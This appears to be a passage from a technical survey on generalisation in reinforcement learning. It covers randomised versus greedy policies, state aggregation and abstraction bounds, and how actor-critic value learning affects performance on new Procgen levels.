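An agent that always goes left gets out on the first try in 70% of such mazes and never gets out of the other 30%. If it has no memory, the situation looks the same after every failure, so it can do better only by randomising. Suppose it goes left with probability p each time. It then needs 1/p tries on average if the exit is on the left and 1/(1 − p) if it is on the right, which gives an overall average of

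$$T(p) = \frac{0.7}{p} + \frac{0.3}{1-p}.$$

The average number of tries is lowest, at about 1.92, when p is about 0.60. Going left 70% of the time, to match the odds, takes 2 tries on average, and so does tossing a fair coin. Ghosh and colleagues derive the general rule for problems of this kind: without discounting, a memoryless agent should choose each action with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that it is right. The agent then tries unlikely options more often than they are right, because an agent that rarely tries an option takes very long to succeed when that option is the right one.

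An agent with memory does better still. It tries left first, then right if that fails, which takes 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 tries on average.

The table adds a familiar maze from training, in which the agent knows where the exit is.

| Policy | Average tries, familiar maze | Average tries, unfamiliar maze |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the best guess | 1 | 30% never get out |
| Randomise in every maze | 1.65 | 1.92 |
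| Randomise only in unfamiliar mazes | 1 | 1.92 |
| Take the best guess, then the other side | 1 | 1.3 |

Only the agent that randomises everywhere performs worse than it could in the familiar maze. Compared with always taking the best guess, it trades performance there for better performance in unfamiliar mazes, but the policy with a memory dominates both.

The example assumes that a failed try only wastes time. If a wrong choice can do damage, the best policy under uncertainty may be to avoid both options. Ghosh and colleagues describe two equally likely environments in which the agent can stay put for no reward or press one of two switches. In the first environment, switch 1 gives a reward of 1 and switch 2 gives a reward of -2. In the second, these rewards are swapped. Pressing either switch repeatedly loses 0.5 per step on average, so an agent without memory should stay put, even though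 staying put is not the best action in either environment.

A policy can also be optimal in nearly every possible environment and still do badly on average. Suppose an action earns 1 per step in 99% of environments and loses 199 per step in the other 1%. Always taking it is optimal in 99% of environments, but loses an average of 1 per step. Tossing a coin between this action and doing nothing loses half as much. By making the rare loss larger, Ghosh and colleagues show that a policy's probability of being optimal can be arbitrarily close to 1 while the policy still does worse than random play.

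### Randomising in the right places

Ghosh and colleagues prove that entropy regularisation, which many algorithms use to reward the agent for keeping its choices varied, can fail almost completely in unfamiliar environments. Such environments may call for some randomness, but this technique encourages it more or less everywhere.

The proof uses a path with repeated forks. Suppose there are ten forks in a row, and the goal is equally likely to be at the end of the all-left route or the all-right route. Every other route leads back to the start. The best memoryless policy picks a side at random at the first fork and then keeps to that side, so half of its attempts succeed. If the agent also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the nine later forks, only 19% of its attempts succeed, and this figure falls as the path gets longer. An agent that never randomises always takes the same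 route, so in at least half of the cases it never reaches the goal.

The agent therefore needs to randomise only where it is unsure, which requires a measure of its uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, LEEP, uses disagreement between four policies as that measure. It trains the policies on different but overlapping samples of the training levels, with a penalty for disagreeing. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. As a result, it almost always takes an action the four agree on, and randomises among their choices when they disagree.

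They compared LEEP with PPO on four Procgen games, training on 200 levels of each. LEEP scored higher on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same on BigFish, and it scored at least as well in training. With only 50 Maze levels to train on, PPO's score on new levels fell as training went on, eventually below that of the untrained, random policy it had started from. LEEP avoided this decline. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in a gridworld of four rooms, a network trained to copy a group of policies in varied situations also generalised significantly better than the original agent.

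However, random moves are a slow way to search a maze. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with a separate policy trained to visit as many different places as possible. The agent follows a group of reward-seeking policies when they agree and the exploring policy when they don't. After training on 200 Maze levels, it solved 83% of new ones, compared with 66% for the best earlier method. The exploring policy also generalised well by itself, scoring only 1.7% lower on new Maze levels than on the training levels, while an agent trained to reach the goal scored 38.8% lower.

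Memory does not guarantee good generalisation either. Zisselman and colleagues trained an agent with a memory on 128 mazes whose walls and goal were invisible. The agent apparently learned to work out from its own movements which of the 128 mazes it was in, rather than learning a general way of searching. It solved 85% of the training mazes but did about as well as random play in new ones. The epistemic POMDP implies that the best policy will generally use memory, but training on a fixed set of mazes can reward an agent for using memory to identify the maze.

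### Sampling actions or taking the most probable one

A trained policy network usually gives a probability for each action. A tester can sample actions from those probabilities or act greedily, always taking the most probable action. The same network can score very differently under the two rules.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured the difference in eight Procgen games. The agents trained with PPO on 200 levels for a fairly short time, then played 100 new ones. The table shows average scores on the new levels for five of the games.

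| Game | Sampled actions | Greedy actions | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| CoinRun | 5.72 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
| Heist | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.15 |
| StarPilot | 18.35 | 17.89 | 1.67 |
| FruitBot | 22.89 | 25.79 | −2.66 |

In Miner, the same networks scored five times as much as random play under one rule for choosing actions and about half as much as random play under the other. The rule made no clear difference in StarPilot, where the networks' action probabilities were most concentrated. In FruitBot, the greedy agents scored higher in all six training runs, and sampling lowered their score by about 11%. Sampling loses reward wherever the agent's most probable action is already the right one.

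These results only partly fit Ghosh and colleagues' argument. Keshari suspects that a greedy agent repeats a failing sequence of moves that a random one would eventually break out of, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. In Miner, the greedy agents also did badly on their training levels, scoring about 1.2 compared with 7.5 for the sampled ones, so at least part of their uncertainty came from incomplete training and not from the novelty of the test levels. In Heist, even the sampled score was no better than random play, so sampling only undid the damage from acting greedily.

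The choice between sampling and greedy actions also changes the generalisation gap. In Heist the gap was 1.54 with sampling and 0.71 with greedy actions, but the greedy agents had the smaller gap because they did worse than random play on both training and new levels. Keshari found 11 published Procgen codebases that test on new levels, and nine of them sampled actions without an explicit setting for this where the test runs.

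An agent that acts greedily can avoid loops by keeping a list of the states it has visited and not returning to them. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) tested both rules on planning problems, after training on small ones, and gave its deterministic policies such a list.

### An early gridworld study

In *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, Charniak (2020) found such loops in very simple grids, with five by five open cells, no inner walls and one goal. Agents trained on between 1 and 16 grids with different starts and goals, then played ten new grids whose goals were in cells that had never held a goal in training. An episode ended after 100 moves. Charniak repeated the procedure 20 times and averaged the results.

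Deep Q-learning, which always takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value at test time, solved 72–100% of the training grids but only 5–9% of the new ones. In nearly every test the agent got stuck in a loop. For example, the highest Q-value might be for moving up in one cell and for moving down in the cell above it. The network had only a single layer of weights, so it barely distinguished between two pictures of the grid with the agent in the same place, even if the goal had moved. The agent therefore kept heading for the training goals.

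Charniak then made four changes, each on top of the previous ones:

- REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that samples its actions, replaced Q-learning.
- The picture of the grid was redrawn with the agent always in the centre, so that a wall on the agent's left looks the same from any cell.
- The network reused the same weights for rotated and mirrored views, so that learning to move left towards a goal also teaches the agent to move right, up or down towards one.
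- An extra term in training encouraged the agent to vary its choices.

| Training grids | Training grids solved, Q-learning | New grids solved, Q-learning | With REINFORCE | With agent-centred view | With symmetry | With varied choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72% | 5% | 28% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 78% | 7% | 24% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 93% | 9% | 26% | 88% | 97% | 100% |
| 2 | 95% | 5% | 20% | 62% | 91% | 96% |
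| 1 | 100% | 7% | 18% | 35% | 89% | 94% |

The first change replaced the learning method as well as the rule for choosing actions, so its result does not show how much randomising alone helped. Charniak found that sampling also helped Q-learning greatly, but set this aside because of other odd behaviour. Even after the improvement, the agents had little skill. An agent moving entirely at random takes about 56 moves on average to get between two cells in a grid of this size, so it would reach the goal within 100 moves more often than not. The REINFORCE agents did so at most 28% of the time, presumably because they still tended to move towards the wrong places.

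The largest gains came from the two changes to how the agent represents the grid, which reduce its uncertainty. For example, an agent that treats left and right alike has fewer possibilities to consider in a new grid. The last change makes the agent's behaviour more varied, which can lengthen its route. With 16 training grids, the agents solved every new grid with or without this change, but it increased their average detour from 0.14 extra moves to 0.28.

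### Bias and overfitting

Built-in symmetry helps in Charniak's grids because the grids really are symmetrical. If a wind always blew from the left, an agent that treated left and right alike would keep making the same mistake however long it trained. François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017), in *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*, describe this as a trade-off between two sources of loss. Let π* be the best possible policy, π_D the policy an agent learns from a limited set of data D, and π_∞ the policy the same agent would learn from unlimited data. Writing V for the expected return,

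$$\mathbb{E}_D\left[V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi_D}\right] = \underbrace{\left(V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi_\infty}\right)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\left[V^{\pi_\infty} - V^{\pi_D}\right]}_{\text{overfitting}}.$$

Bias is the performance an agent loses because of its simplifications, and more data cannot remove it. Overfitting is the additional loss from having too little data. For state abstractions, bias corresponds to approximation error and overfitting to estimation error.

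A three-by-three grid shows how a simplification can help. The agent starts in the centre. Walking out of the left side always leads to a reward of 0.6. Each attempt to walk out of the right side succeeds only a quarter of the time, but success leads to a reward of 1. Collecting a reward takes one more step and returns the agent to the centre. Going left is better because it earns 0.6 every three steps, or 0.2 per step, while going right earns 1 every six steps on average, or about 0.17 per step.

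Now suppose the agent has tried each action only once in each cell. The chance that at least one of its three attempts to leave from the right side succeeded is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. If one did, an agent that assumes an action always has the result it saw will infer that this exit always works. It expects a reward of 1 every three steps, or every four if the exit is in a corner. It therefore goes right, which is the best policy for the environment it has inferred but not for the real one.

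One remedy is to ignore which row the agent is in and pool the three attempts. If one of the three succeeded, going right appears to earn 1 every five steps. That equals the 0.2 per step from going left, and any discounting makes going left the better choice. The agent now makes the mistake only if at least two attempts succeeded, which happens about 16% of the time. This simplification introduces no bias because the row makes no difference here.

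A second remedy is to make the agent short-sighted. If it plans with a discount factor below about 0.69, a guaranteed reward of 1 through a corner looks worse than 0.6 on the left, because the corner route takes one step longer. Only a lucky attempt from the middle row can still mislead the agent, so the chance of a mistake falls from 58% to 25%. But this introduces bias. In a grid where a corner exit really did work every time, the short-sighted agent would still collect 0.2 per step instead of 0.25, even with unlimited data.

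François-Lavet and colleagues prove limits on both kinds of loss for an agent that cannot see the full state and relies on a summary of what it has observed. Let ε measure how far the agent's beliefs about the hidden state can be off because it uses the summary instead of its full history. With rewards between 0 and R_max, the bias is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

François-Lavet and colleagues' limit on overfitting grows roughly with the square root of the number of different summaries and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data for each combination of summary and action. An extra detail is worth including only if it improves the agent's knowledge of the hidden state enough to outweigh the added risk of overfitting. The limit is too loose to pick the right level of detail in practice, so they recommend testing different levels on data held back from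 training.

They also tested the idea on 50 small, randomly generated environments with hidden states. Some agents used only the current observation, and others also used the last one or two observations and actions. The agents learned from 2 to 5,000 recorded episodes of random behaviour. The agents with the shortest histories scored highest when there were only a few episodes, but those with longer histories overtook them as the data increased.

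Agents that used a neural network instead of simple counts lost less when data were scarce and did about as well when data were plentiful. A better learning method can therefore remove part of the apparent trade-off between performance with scarce data and performance with plentiful data, although longer histories still led to more overfitting.

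## What happens when an agent keeps one value for many situations?

An agent that keeps a separate value for every state learns nothing about one state from its experience in another. Pooling experience across states lets it do so, and this did no harm in the three-by-three grid with two exits, where the pooled rows did not differ. If the pooled states do differ, their shared value is a compromise, influenced most by the states the agent visits most often in training.

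### Averaging over a group

State aggregation divides the states into groups and keeps one set of Q-values for each group. The rule that assigns states to groups is a state abstraction, and keeping one value per group is coarse value aggregation. Suppose that every episode lasts one step and that the agent tries each action equally often in every state. The merged Q-value of action a in group x then settles at

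$$\bar{Q}(x,a) = \sum_{s \in x} w(s)\,Q(s,a), \qquad w(s) = \frac{d(s)}{\sum_{s' \in x} d(s')},$$

where d(s) is how often training visits state s. The weights within a group add up to 1.

An agent might group two states, A and B. In A, going left earns 10 and going right earns 8. In B, left earns 4 and right earns 9. If A accounts for a share w of the visits, the merged value of left is 10w + 4(1 − w), or 4 + 6w, and the merged value of right is 8w + 9(1 − w), or 9 − w. Left has the higher value once w exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

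Suppose A makes up 90% of the visits in training. The merged values are then 9.4 for left and 8.1 for right, so the agent goes left in both states. Left is the best action in A, but in B it is worth 5 less than right, so the agent loses an average of 0.5 per visit. If B later makes up 90% of the visits, the same agent loses an average of 4.5 per visit, although neither state has changed.

A small part of that loss is approximation error. When B is common, an agent that has to take the same action in both states does best by going right, which loses 2 in A and so 0.2 on average. The remaining 4.3 arises because the agent weights the states in the same proportions as in training, and more training with the same mix would not reduce it.

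Suppose a state C belongs to the same group but never appears in training. In C, left earns 9 and right earns 6. The merged agent goes left, which is the best action. An agent with a separate value for every state has no information about C. If it chooses left or right with equal probability, it earns 1.5 less on average than the merged agent.

| Agent | Average loss, 90% A | Average loss, 90% B | Average loss in C |
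|---|---|---|---|
| Separate values | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Merged values, trained with 90% A | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Merged values, trained with half A and half B | 1.8 | 0.2 | 3 |

The last row shows that merging does not always help in a new state. After training on an even mix, the agent goes right everywhere and does worse in C than a coin toss would. The merged value is useful in C only if C resembles the states that dominated training.

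The agent with separate values does better on the training mix than the one that merged them after training with 90% A, but worse in C. An agent could avoid this trade-off by keeping both kinds of value. If it used separate values in A and B and the group's value in C, it would lose nothing in any column.

*Dynamic Choice of State Abstraction in Q-Learning* (Tamassia, Zambetta and colleagues, 2016) describes a Pac-Man agent that stores values for detailed states and can pool them into coarser groups. Before each move, the agent looks for the most detailed grouping in which one action is clearly best, meaning that the lowest plausible value of that action is above the highest plausible value of every other. It therefore relies mostly on coarse groups at first and uses detailed states more often later. The agent did significantly better than ordinary Q-learning during training and no worse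 in the long run. The experiment measured how fast the agent learned one game and did not include new mazes.

### Belonging to several groups

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation* (1994), let a state belong to several groups at once. State s belongs to group x with probability P(x|s), and its Q-value is an average of the groups' values:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_x P(x \mid s)\,Q(x,a).$$

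Suppose there are two groups. State A belongs to the first with probability 0.9 and to the second with probability 0.1, while state B belongs to the first with probability 0.1 and to the second with probability 0.9. If A makes up 90% of training, almost all the experience in the first group comes from A, while the second group gets equal amounts from A and B. The estimates for left and right are 9.6 and 8.1 in A, and 7.3 and 8.5 in B. The agent now takes the best action in both states, so it loses no reward whichever state is common at test time, even though its estimate for left in B is more than 3 too high. Using two groups for two states saves no memory, but the same blending works when there are far more states than groups.

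In longer episodes, a merged value also depends on other merged values, because the value of an action includes the value of whatever state comes next. Singh and colleagues proved that Q-learning with soft aggregation converges, with probability one, to the solution of

$$Q(x,a) = \sum_s P^{\pi}(s \mid x)\Bigl[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_y P(y \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(y,a')\Bigr].$$

P^π(s|x) is the share of group x's experience that comes from state s, R(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and P(y|s,a) is the probability that the next state belongs to group y.

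The proof requires the groups and the agent's policy to stay fixed. The policy must sometimes try every action in every state, and it must keep returning the agent to all the states with stable frequencies. Agents usually change their policy as they learn, so the result does not cover most learning agents.

Even when the conditions hold, the values can be wrong. Singh and colleagues point out that the final Q-values depend on the policy that gathered the experience. Ordinary Q-learning, which keeps a separate entry for each state, reaches the same values under any policy that keeps trying every action in every state. The merged values also satisfy the equation only for groups of states, so the estimate for an individual state will generally differ from the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. This difference is called the Bellman error.

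Singh and colleagues therefore proposed adjusting the membership probabilities to reduce this error. They tested the method on random environments with 20 states, using 2, 4, 10 or 20 groups, and the remaining error was smaller with more groups. They only estimated the values of a fixed policy, so the tests did not show whether an agent would choose better actions.

### How much merging can cost

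Merging does little damage if the states in each group have similar values. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved a limit on the loss. Suppose an abstraction puts two states in the same group only if their optimal Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. Then, for every state s,

$$V^{*}(s) - V^{\pi_{\phi}}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

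V*(s) is the best possible return from s. π_φ is the best policy in a simplified environment whose states are the groups, and V^{π_φ}(s) is the return it earns from s in the real environment. The rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the simplified environment's rewards and transitions must be weighted averages over each group's members, with any choice of weights.

The factors reflect how errors build up. Each merged value depends on the merged values that follow it, so a merged Q-value can be wrong by as much as ε/(1 − γ). When the agent compares two actions, it may overrate one and underrate the other, which doubles the possible mistake. The agent can make such a mistake on every step, which gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

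If gamma is 0.9, no return can exceed 10. An ε of 0.01 then limits the loss to 2, but an ε of 0.05 limits it only to 10, which the loss could never exceed anyway. The bound is therefore useful only when the Q-values in a group agree to within less than half a percent of the highest possible return. The bound doesn't help with A and B, because scaling their rewards down to between 0 and 1 makes ε equal to 0.6. With a single step, that gives a limit of 1.2, which is more than the agent could lose.

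The bound holds for each state separately, so it still holds if the states occur more or less often at test time. It also covers unseen states, provided their Q-values are similar to those of the rest of their group. But it covers only approximation error, because it assumes that the agent has solved the simplified environment exactly. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) builds on this analysis for agents restricted to a subset of their actions. The terms in its bound that come from merging states also grow as the groups get coarser.

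Although Abel and colleagues' bound holds for any weights, the choice of weights can have a large effect on the actual loss. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, gives an example with costs, which the agent tries to keep low. One group contains the odd-numbered states and the other the even-numbered ones. With one convenient choice of numbers, the costs are as follows:

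- State 1 costs nothing and leads back to itself.
- Every other odd state costs 1 and leads to state 1.
- In state 2, the agent can move to state 1 for free or pay a fee to stay put.
- Every other even state pays the agent 1 and leads to state 2.

The best policy is to move from state 2 to state 1 and never pay anything again. But if there are many states and the merged values weight them all equally, an odd state appears to cost 1 and to lead to another odd state, which also appears to cost 1, and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, these imagined costs add up to about 10. By the same reasoning, the even group appears to be worth about 10. The agent will therefore pay a fee of almost 18 on every step to stay in state 2.

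In reality, the agent spends nearly all its time in states 1 and 2. If the weights reflect this, both groups have a value of about zero and the agent moves to state 1. Van Roy proved a much lower limit on the loss when the weights match how often the agent's final policy visits each state. With a discount factor of 0.99, this limit is 200 times lower than the one for arbitrary weights. The comparison assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and it becomes exact only as the discount factor approaches 1. The weights and the final policy also depend on each other through the values, and Van Roy knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find a consistent solution.

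Weighting by visits makes merged values most accurate in the states the agent visits most often. This explains why this weighting works so well in Van Roy's example and so badly with A and B, where the test changed which state was common.

### Why exact values need more detail than a policy

A neural network computes all its values from one set of adjustable numbers, without a list of groups, so training on one state also changes its estimates for others. Which states share a value depends on the features the network has learned to detect. Researchers at first worried more that these features would be too detailed than that they would be too coarse.

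In the Procgen game Ninja, the player has to reach a goal somewhere to the right. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compared two levels whose opening screens differ only in the background and the colour of the walls. A trained PPO agent finished one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, so with a discount factor of 0.999, the final reward of 10 is worth about 9.8 at the start of the first level and 9.5 at the start of the second. The best action is to go right in both openings, so a policy can treat them as the same situation. To predict both values exactly, however, a network has to recognise the level, and the background colour is enough for that.

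Many agents of this kind have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates values. When the agent learned from images, the two usually shared most of a network. Raileanu and Fergus argued that because the critic has to recognise levels, the shared network fills with details such as background colours, and that the actor starts to rely on them.

Among PPO agents trained on between 200 and 10,000 levels, those with more training levels scored higher on new levels and predicted values less accurately. This correlation is weak evidence that accurate values harm generalisation, because the number of levels could cause both effects. More levels are harder to memorise, and they also teach a better policy.

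Raileanu and Fergus provide more direct evidence from a comparison on four games. They gave the actor and critic separate networks, but also trained the actor's network to predict either values or advantages, because an actor trained alone learned poorly. Predicting advantages led to better scores than predicting values, on both training and new levels. An advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average, so it depends less on the length of the level.

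Raileanu and Fergus compared their method, DAAC, with Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) on all 16 Procgen games. PPG also separates the networks, but it trains the actor's network to predict values. With PPO's score set to 100, PPG scored higher on training levels (144.5 to DAAC's 131.0), while DAAC scored higher on new ones (162.3 to PPG's 152.2). DAAC's advantage on new levels depended on tuning. Its original results used different settings for different games. When Moon, Lee and Song (2022) reran both methods with the same settings for every game, in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, PPG scored 160.3 on new levels and DAAC scored 136.7.

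### Networks that memorise values

Moon and colleagues looked for signs that critics memorise. They measured stiffness, which compares the changes that two states would make to the network:

$$\rho(s,s') = \frac{g(s) \cdot g(s')}{\lVert g(s)\rVert\,\lVert g(s')\rVert},$$

where g(s) is the direction in which training on state s would move the network's parameters. A stiffness near 1 means that learning about one state also improves the estimate for the other. If stiffness is low, the network has to learn the states more or less one by one.

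In PPG agents, the critic's stiffness fell as the number of training levels rose towards 200. Total experience stayed the same, so the critic saw less of each level. Moon and colleagues argue that this made it rely more on memorising. More levels can therefore make values harder to learn even while they improve the policy.

The researchers first tried to constrain the critic directly by lowering its discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995 or by penalising large value estimates. Both changes improved average scores on training and new levels. In the game BigFish, though, the value estimates stopped rising too early and stayed below the true values.

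The paper proposes Delayed-Critic Policy Gradient (DCPG), which updates the critic less often and on more data. It alternates between two phases. In the first, the actor learns from each new batch of experience while a penalty keeps the critic's estimates close to what they were. In the second, the critic learns from several stored batches together while a penalty keeps the actor's choices unchanged. The value estimates are too low at first because they lag behind the improving policy, but they catch up later.

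With PPO's score again set to 100, DCPG averaged 184.5 on new levels, compared with 160.3 for PPG. Adding a task in which the network had to recognise valid sequences of states and actions raised the score to 202.2. DCPG did better than PPG in nine games, worse in six and the same in one. It scored 23.1 to PPG's 16.4 in BigFish, but 6.3 to PPG's 7.7 in CaveFlyer. In CoinRun, it scored 8.5, slightly below PPO's 8.8.

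DCPG also learned its training levels faster, so its success does not show that an agent must perform worse on its training levels to generalise. Its value estimates eventually reached the true values, so they did not stay coarse. The benefit seems to come from avoiding values fitted to small amounts of recent experience.

### Learning the sharp differences first

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) traced memorisation to temporal-difference learning, the usual way agents learn values. In this method, which includes Q-learning, an agent corrects its estimate for a state by comparing it with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Monte Carlo learning instead compares the estimate with the return the agent went on to earn.

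Suppose an agent uses temporal-difference learning with a discount factor of 0.9, and every value estimate is too high by 1. The next state's estimate cancels most of the mistake, leaving an error of only 1 − 0.9, or 0.1. If the estimates are instead alternately too high and too low by 1 from one step to the next, the two mistakes add up, and the error is 1 + 0.9, or 1.9. The agent therefore corrects the alternating mistake 19 times as fast as the uniform one.

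Lyle and colleagues derived the general rule for a table of values under a fixed policy. They split the errors into patterns, each with a number λ that describes how the pattern changes from one state to the next. For a pattern that is the same everywhere, λ is 1, and for one that flips its sign at every step, λ is −1. After training for a time t, the remaining fraction of each pattern is

$$e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda)}.$$

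Monte Carlo learning shrinks all patterns of error in the values at the same rate. Temporal-difference learning removes errors in the sharp differences between neighbouring states first and errors in the overall level of the values last.

This order matters little for a table, because a table does not generalise between states. A network must learn to tell neighbouring states apart to fit sharp differences, and it acquires features for this early in training. In one experiment, researchers trained networks on rapidly varying targets and then on an ordinary value function. The networks had trouble with states that lay between the ones they had trained on.

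Full agents showed the same tendency. On tasks with frequent rewards, networks trained by temporal-difference learning generalised less between states than untrained networks did. Their updates resembled those of a table, whereas in networks trained with policy-gradient methods, an update for one state had a large effect on the policy in others. Lyle and colleagues then trained fresh networks to copy the finished policies, so that these networks skipped the early stages of value learning. The copies did better on new Procgen levels and were more robust to disturbances in their input. In a doctoral thesis that covers this work, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) attributes the memorisation to the unstructured targets that agents have to predict early in training.

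### When predicting values helps the actor

Earlier studies disagreed about whether an actor's network should learn to predict values. Raileanu and Fergus found that this hurt generalisation, while PPG and DCPG relied on it. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this disagreement to differences in how varied the data are in each update.

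An actor and a critic need different information, as in the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent accepts or rejects each part, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. To act perfectly, the actor only has to sort situations into two groups, "accept" and "reject". The critic has to track how many parts remain, because each one is another chance to earn a reward. The critic's ideal grouping is useless to the actor, since it does not separate good parts from defective ones.

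Trained networks showed a similar division between actor and critic. Garcin and colleagues measured how much information each network's features contained about which training level the agent was in. When they gave PPO's actor and critic separate networks, this information fell by 20% in the actor and rose by 35% in the critic, compared with a shared network. They also proved that the generalisation gap has an upper limit, which falls as the actor's features contain less information about the level. The separate networks outperformed a shared network even when it had four times as many parameters.

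The researchers varied how much stored experience PPG used each time it trained the actor's network to predict values. Small batches did not improve performance, but large and varied ones did. A large batch covers many levels, so the network benefits from learning features that predict value in all of them, such as being close to an enemy. With a small batch, the network can rely on details specific to a few levels. DCPG's rare, large updates fit this explanation.

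The critic still affects the actor when the two have separate networks. After the separation, the actor's features contained 37% more information about values, even though the actor was not trained to predict them. The critic's estimates influence which actions the policy favours, and so which situations the agent visits. Garcin and colleagues found that the agent collected experience from which values were easier to predict. When they strengthened this effect by giving the critic a further training objective based on differences in value, performance generally fell.

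*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) limits how much errors in value estimates can compound. After training on 200 levels of each Procgen game, its agents had their largest gains over PPO on new levels in games with varied images and layouts. PPO is a different kind of algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of this limit.

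### One critic for many levels

The strongest evidence against using one value for many situations comes from *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies agents that use one policy for many levels, with a critic that is not given the level as input. If levels produce similar inputs to the critic but have different values, its best estimate is their average. That average distorts the advantages the actor learns from.

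Suppose an easy level and a hard level occur equally often and look identical when the agent chooses an action. In the easy level, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives 0.9. In the hard level, action 1 gives 0.2 and action 2 gives 0. Action 1 is better in both. Once the policy almost always takes it, the values of the two levels are 1 and 0.2, and a critic that cannot distinguish them converges to their average, 0.6.

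| Level and action | Reward | Advantage with one value for both levels | Advantage with a value for each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, action 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Easy, action 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Hard, action 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Hard, action 2 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

Using one value for both levels encourages the wrong action in the easy level and discourages the right action in the hard one. In general, if V_z is the value in level z and V̄ is the average across levels, using V̄ in place of V_z shifts every advantage in that level by V_z − V̄.

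These shifts cancel out when averaged over the two levels. In both columns, the average advantage is 0 for action 1 and −0.15 for action 2. The difference matters because each real update uses only a limited sample, as in Suau's comparison of Q-values with advantages. For one-step problems in which all levels have the same best action, Liu and colleagues proved that both kinds of critic eventually lead to the best policy. With a value for each level, there comes a point after which every update moves the policy in the right direction. With one merged value, if the best action earns different amounts in different levels, some updates will always move the policy in the wrong direction, although by smaller amounts over time.

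Their remedy is to give the critic the level's number. The actor never receives it, so the finished policy can run in levels that have no number. In one version, the critic has shared features and a separate output for every level. The researchers trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and tested them on 600 new ones. Compared with an ordinary critic, separate outputs raised the average score by 24.2% on training levels and by 40.8% on new levels. The gains on both sets show that merging the values of different levels hurt the agent and was not needed for generalisation.

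Scores on new levels rose from 8.0 to 13.1 in StarPilot and from 4.4 to 9.0 in BossFight, but fell slightly in Heist and Plunder. The agents with an ordinary critic were weak. In Moon and colleagues' experiments, PPO scored 25.8 on new StarPilot levels after the same number of training steps. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but it is unclear how much a stronger agent would gain.

Smaller experiments support the explanation. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, Liu and colleagues trained agents on two levels with different gravity. Giving the critic a separate output for each level helped, after a slow start while it learned the harder level's values. Separate outputs made no clear difference when both levels had the same gravity, and so the same values. Adding outputs without giving the critic the level's identity didn't help either, so the extra parameters don't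 explain the improvement.

Liu and colleagues also tested how far the separation should go, using BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground. After training on 100 terrains, the agent with an ordinary critic averaged 90.7 on new terrains, compared with 190.4 for the agent with separate outputs. Giving each terrain its own value network made learning much slower, because the critic could no longer reuse what it had learned on other terrains. Giving the actor the terrain number as well made performance collapse on both training and new terrains.

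## How coarse should an agent's picture of the world be?

In the BipedalWalker experiment, giving the terrain's number to the critic helped the agent, but giving it to the actor as well ruined the agent's performance. The same distinction can therefore be useful for one purpose and harmful for another. A state abstraction keeps or drops a distinction for the whole agent, and the agent cannot learn different behaviour for situations it cannot tell apart. Its designer has to choose how many distinctions to keep, and which ones.

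### Which distinctions an agent can drop

In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman ordered the known kinds of state abstraction by what two states must share before an agent may merge them. Walsh, Li and Littman then examined which kinds an agent can carry from one task to another in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*.

The strictest kind of state abstraction merges two states only if each action earns the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each group of states. Progressively looser kinds require the two states to have the same Q-values under every policy, the same Q-values under the best policy, or a shared best action with the same value. The loosest kind requires only a shared best action. Two states that meet one of these conditions also meet all the looser ones, so the groups can get larger at each step.

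| What merged states share | Planning with the groups | Q-learning with the groups | Variables kept in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy | Not tried |
| Q-values under every policy | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy | Not tried |
| Q-values under the best policy | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy | X, Y, colour |
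| Best action and its value | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy, but the values may never settle | X, Y |
| Best action only | Can go wrong | Can go wrong | X |

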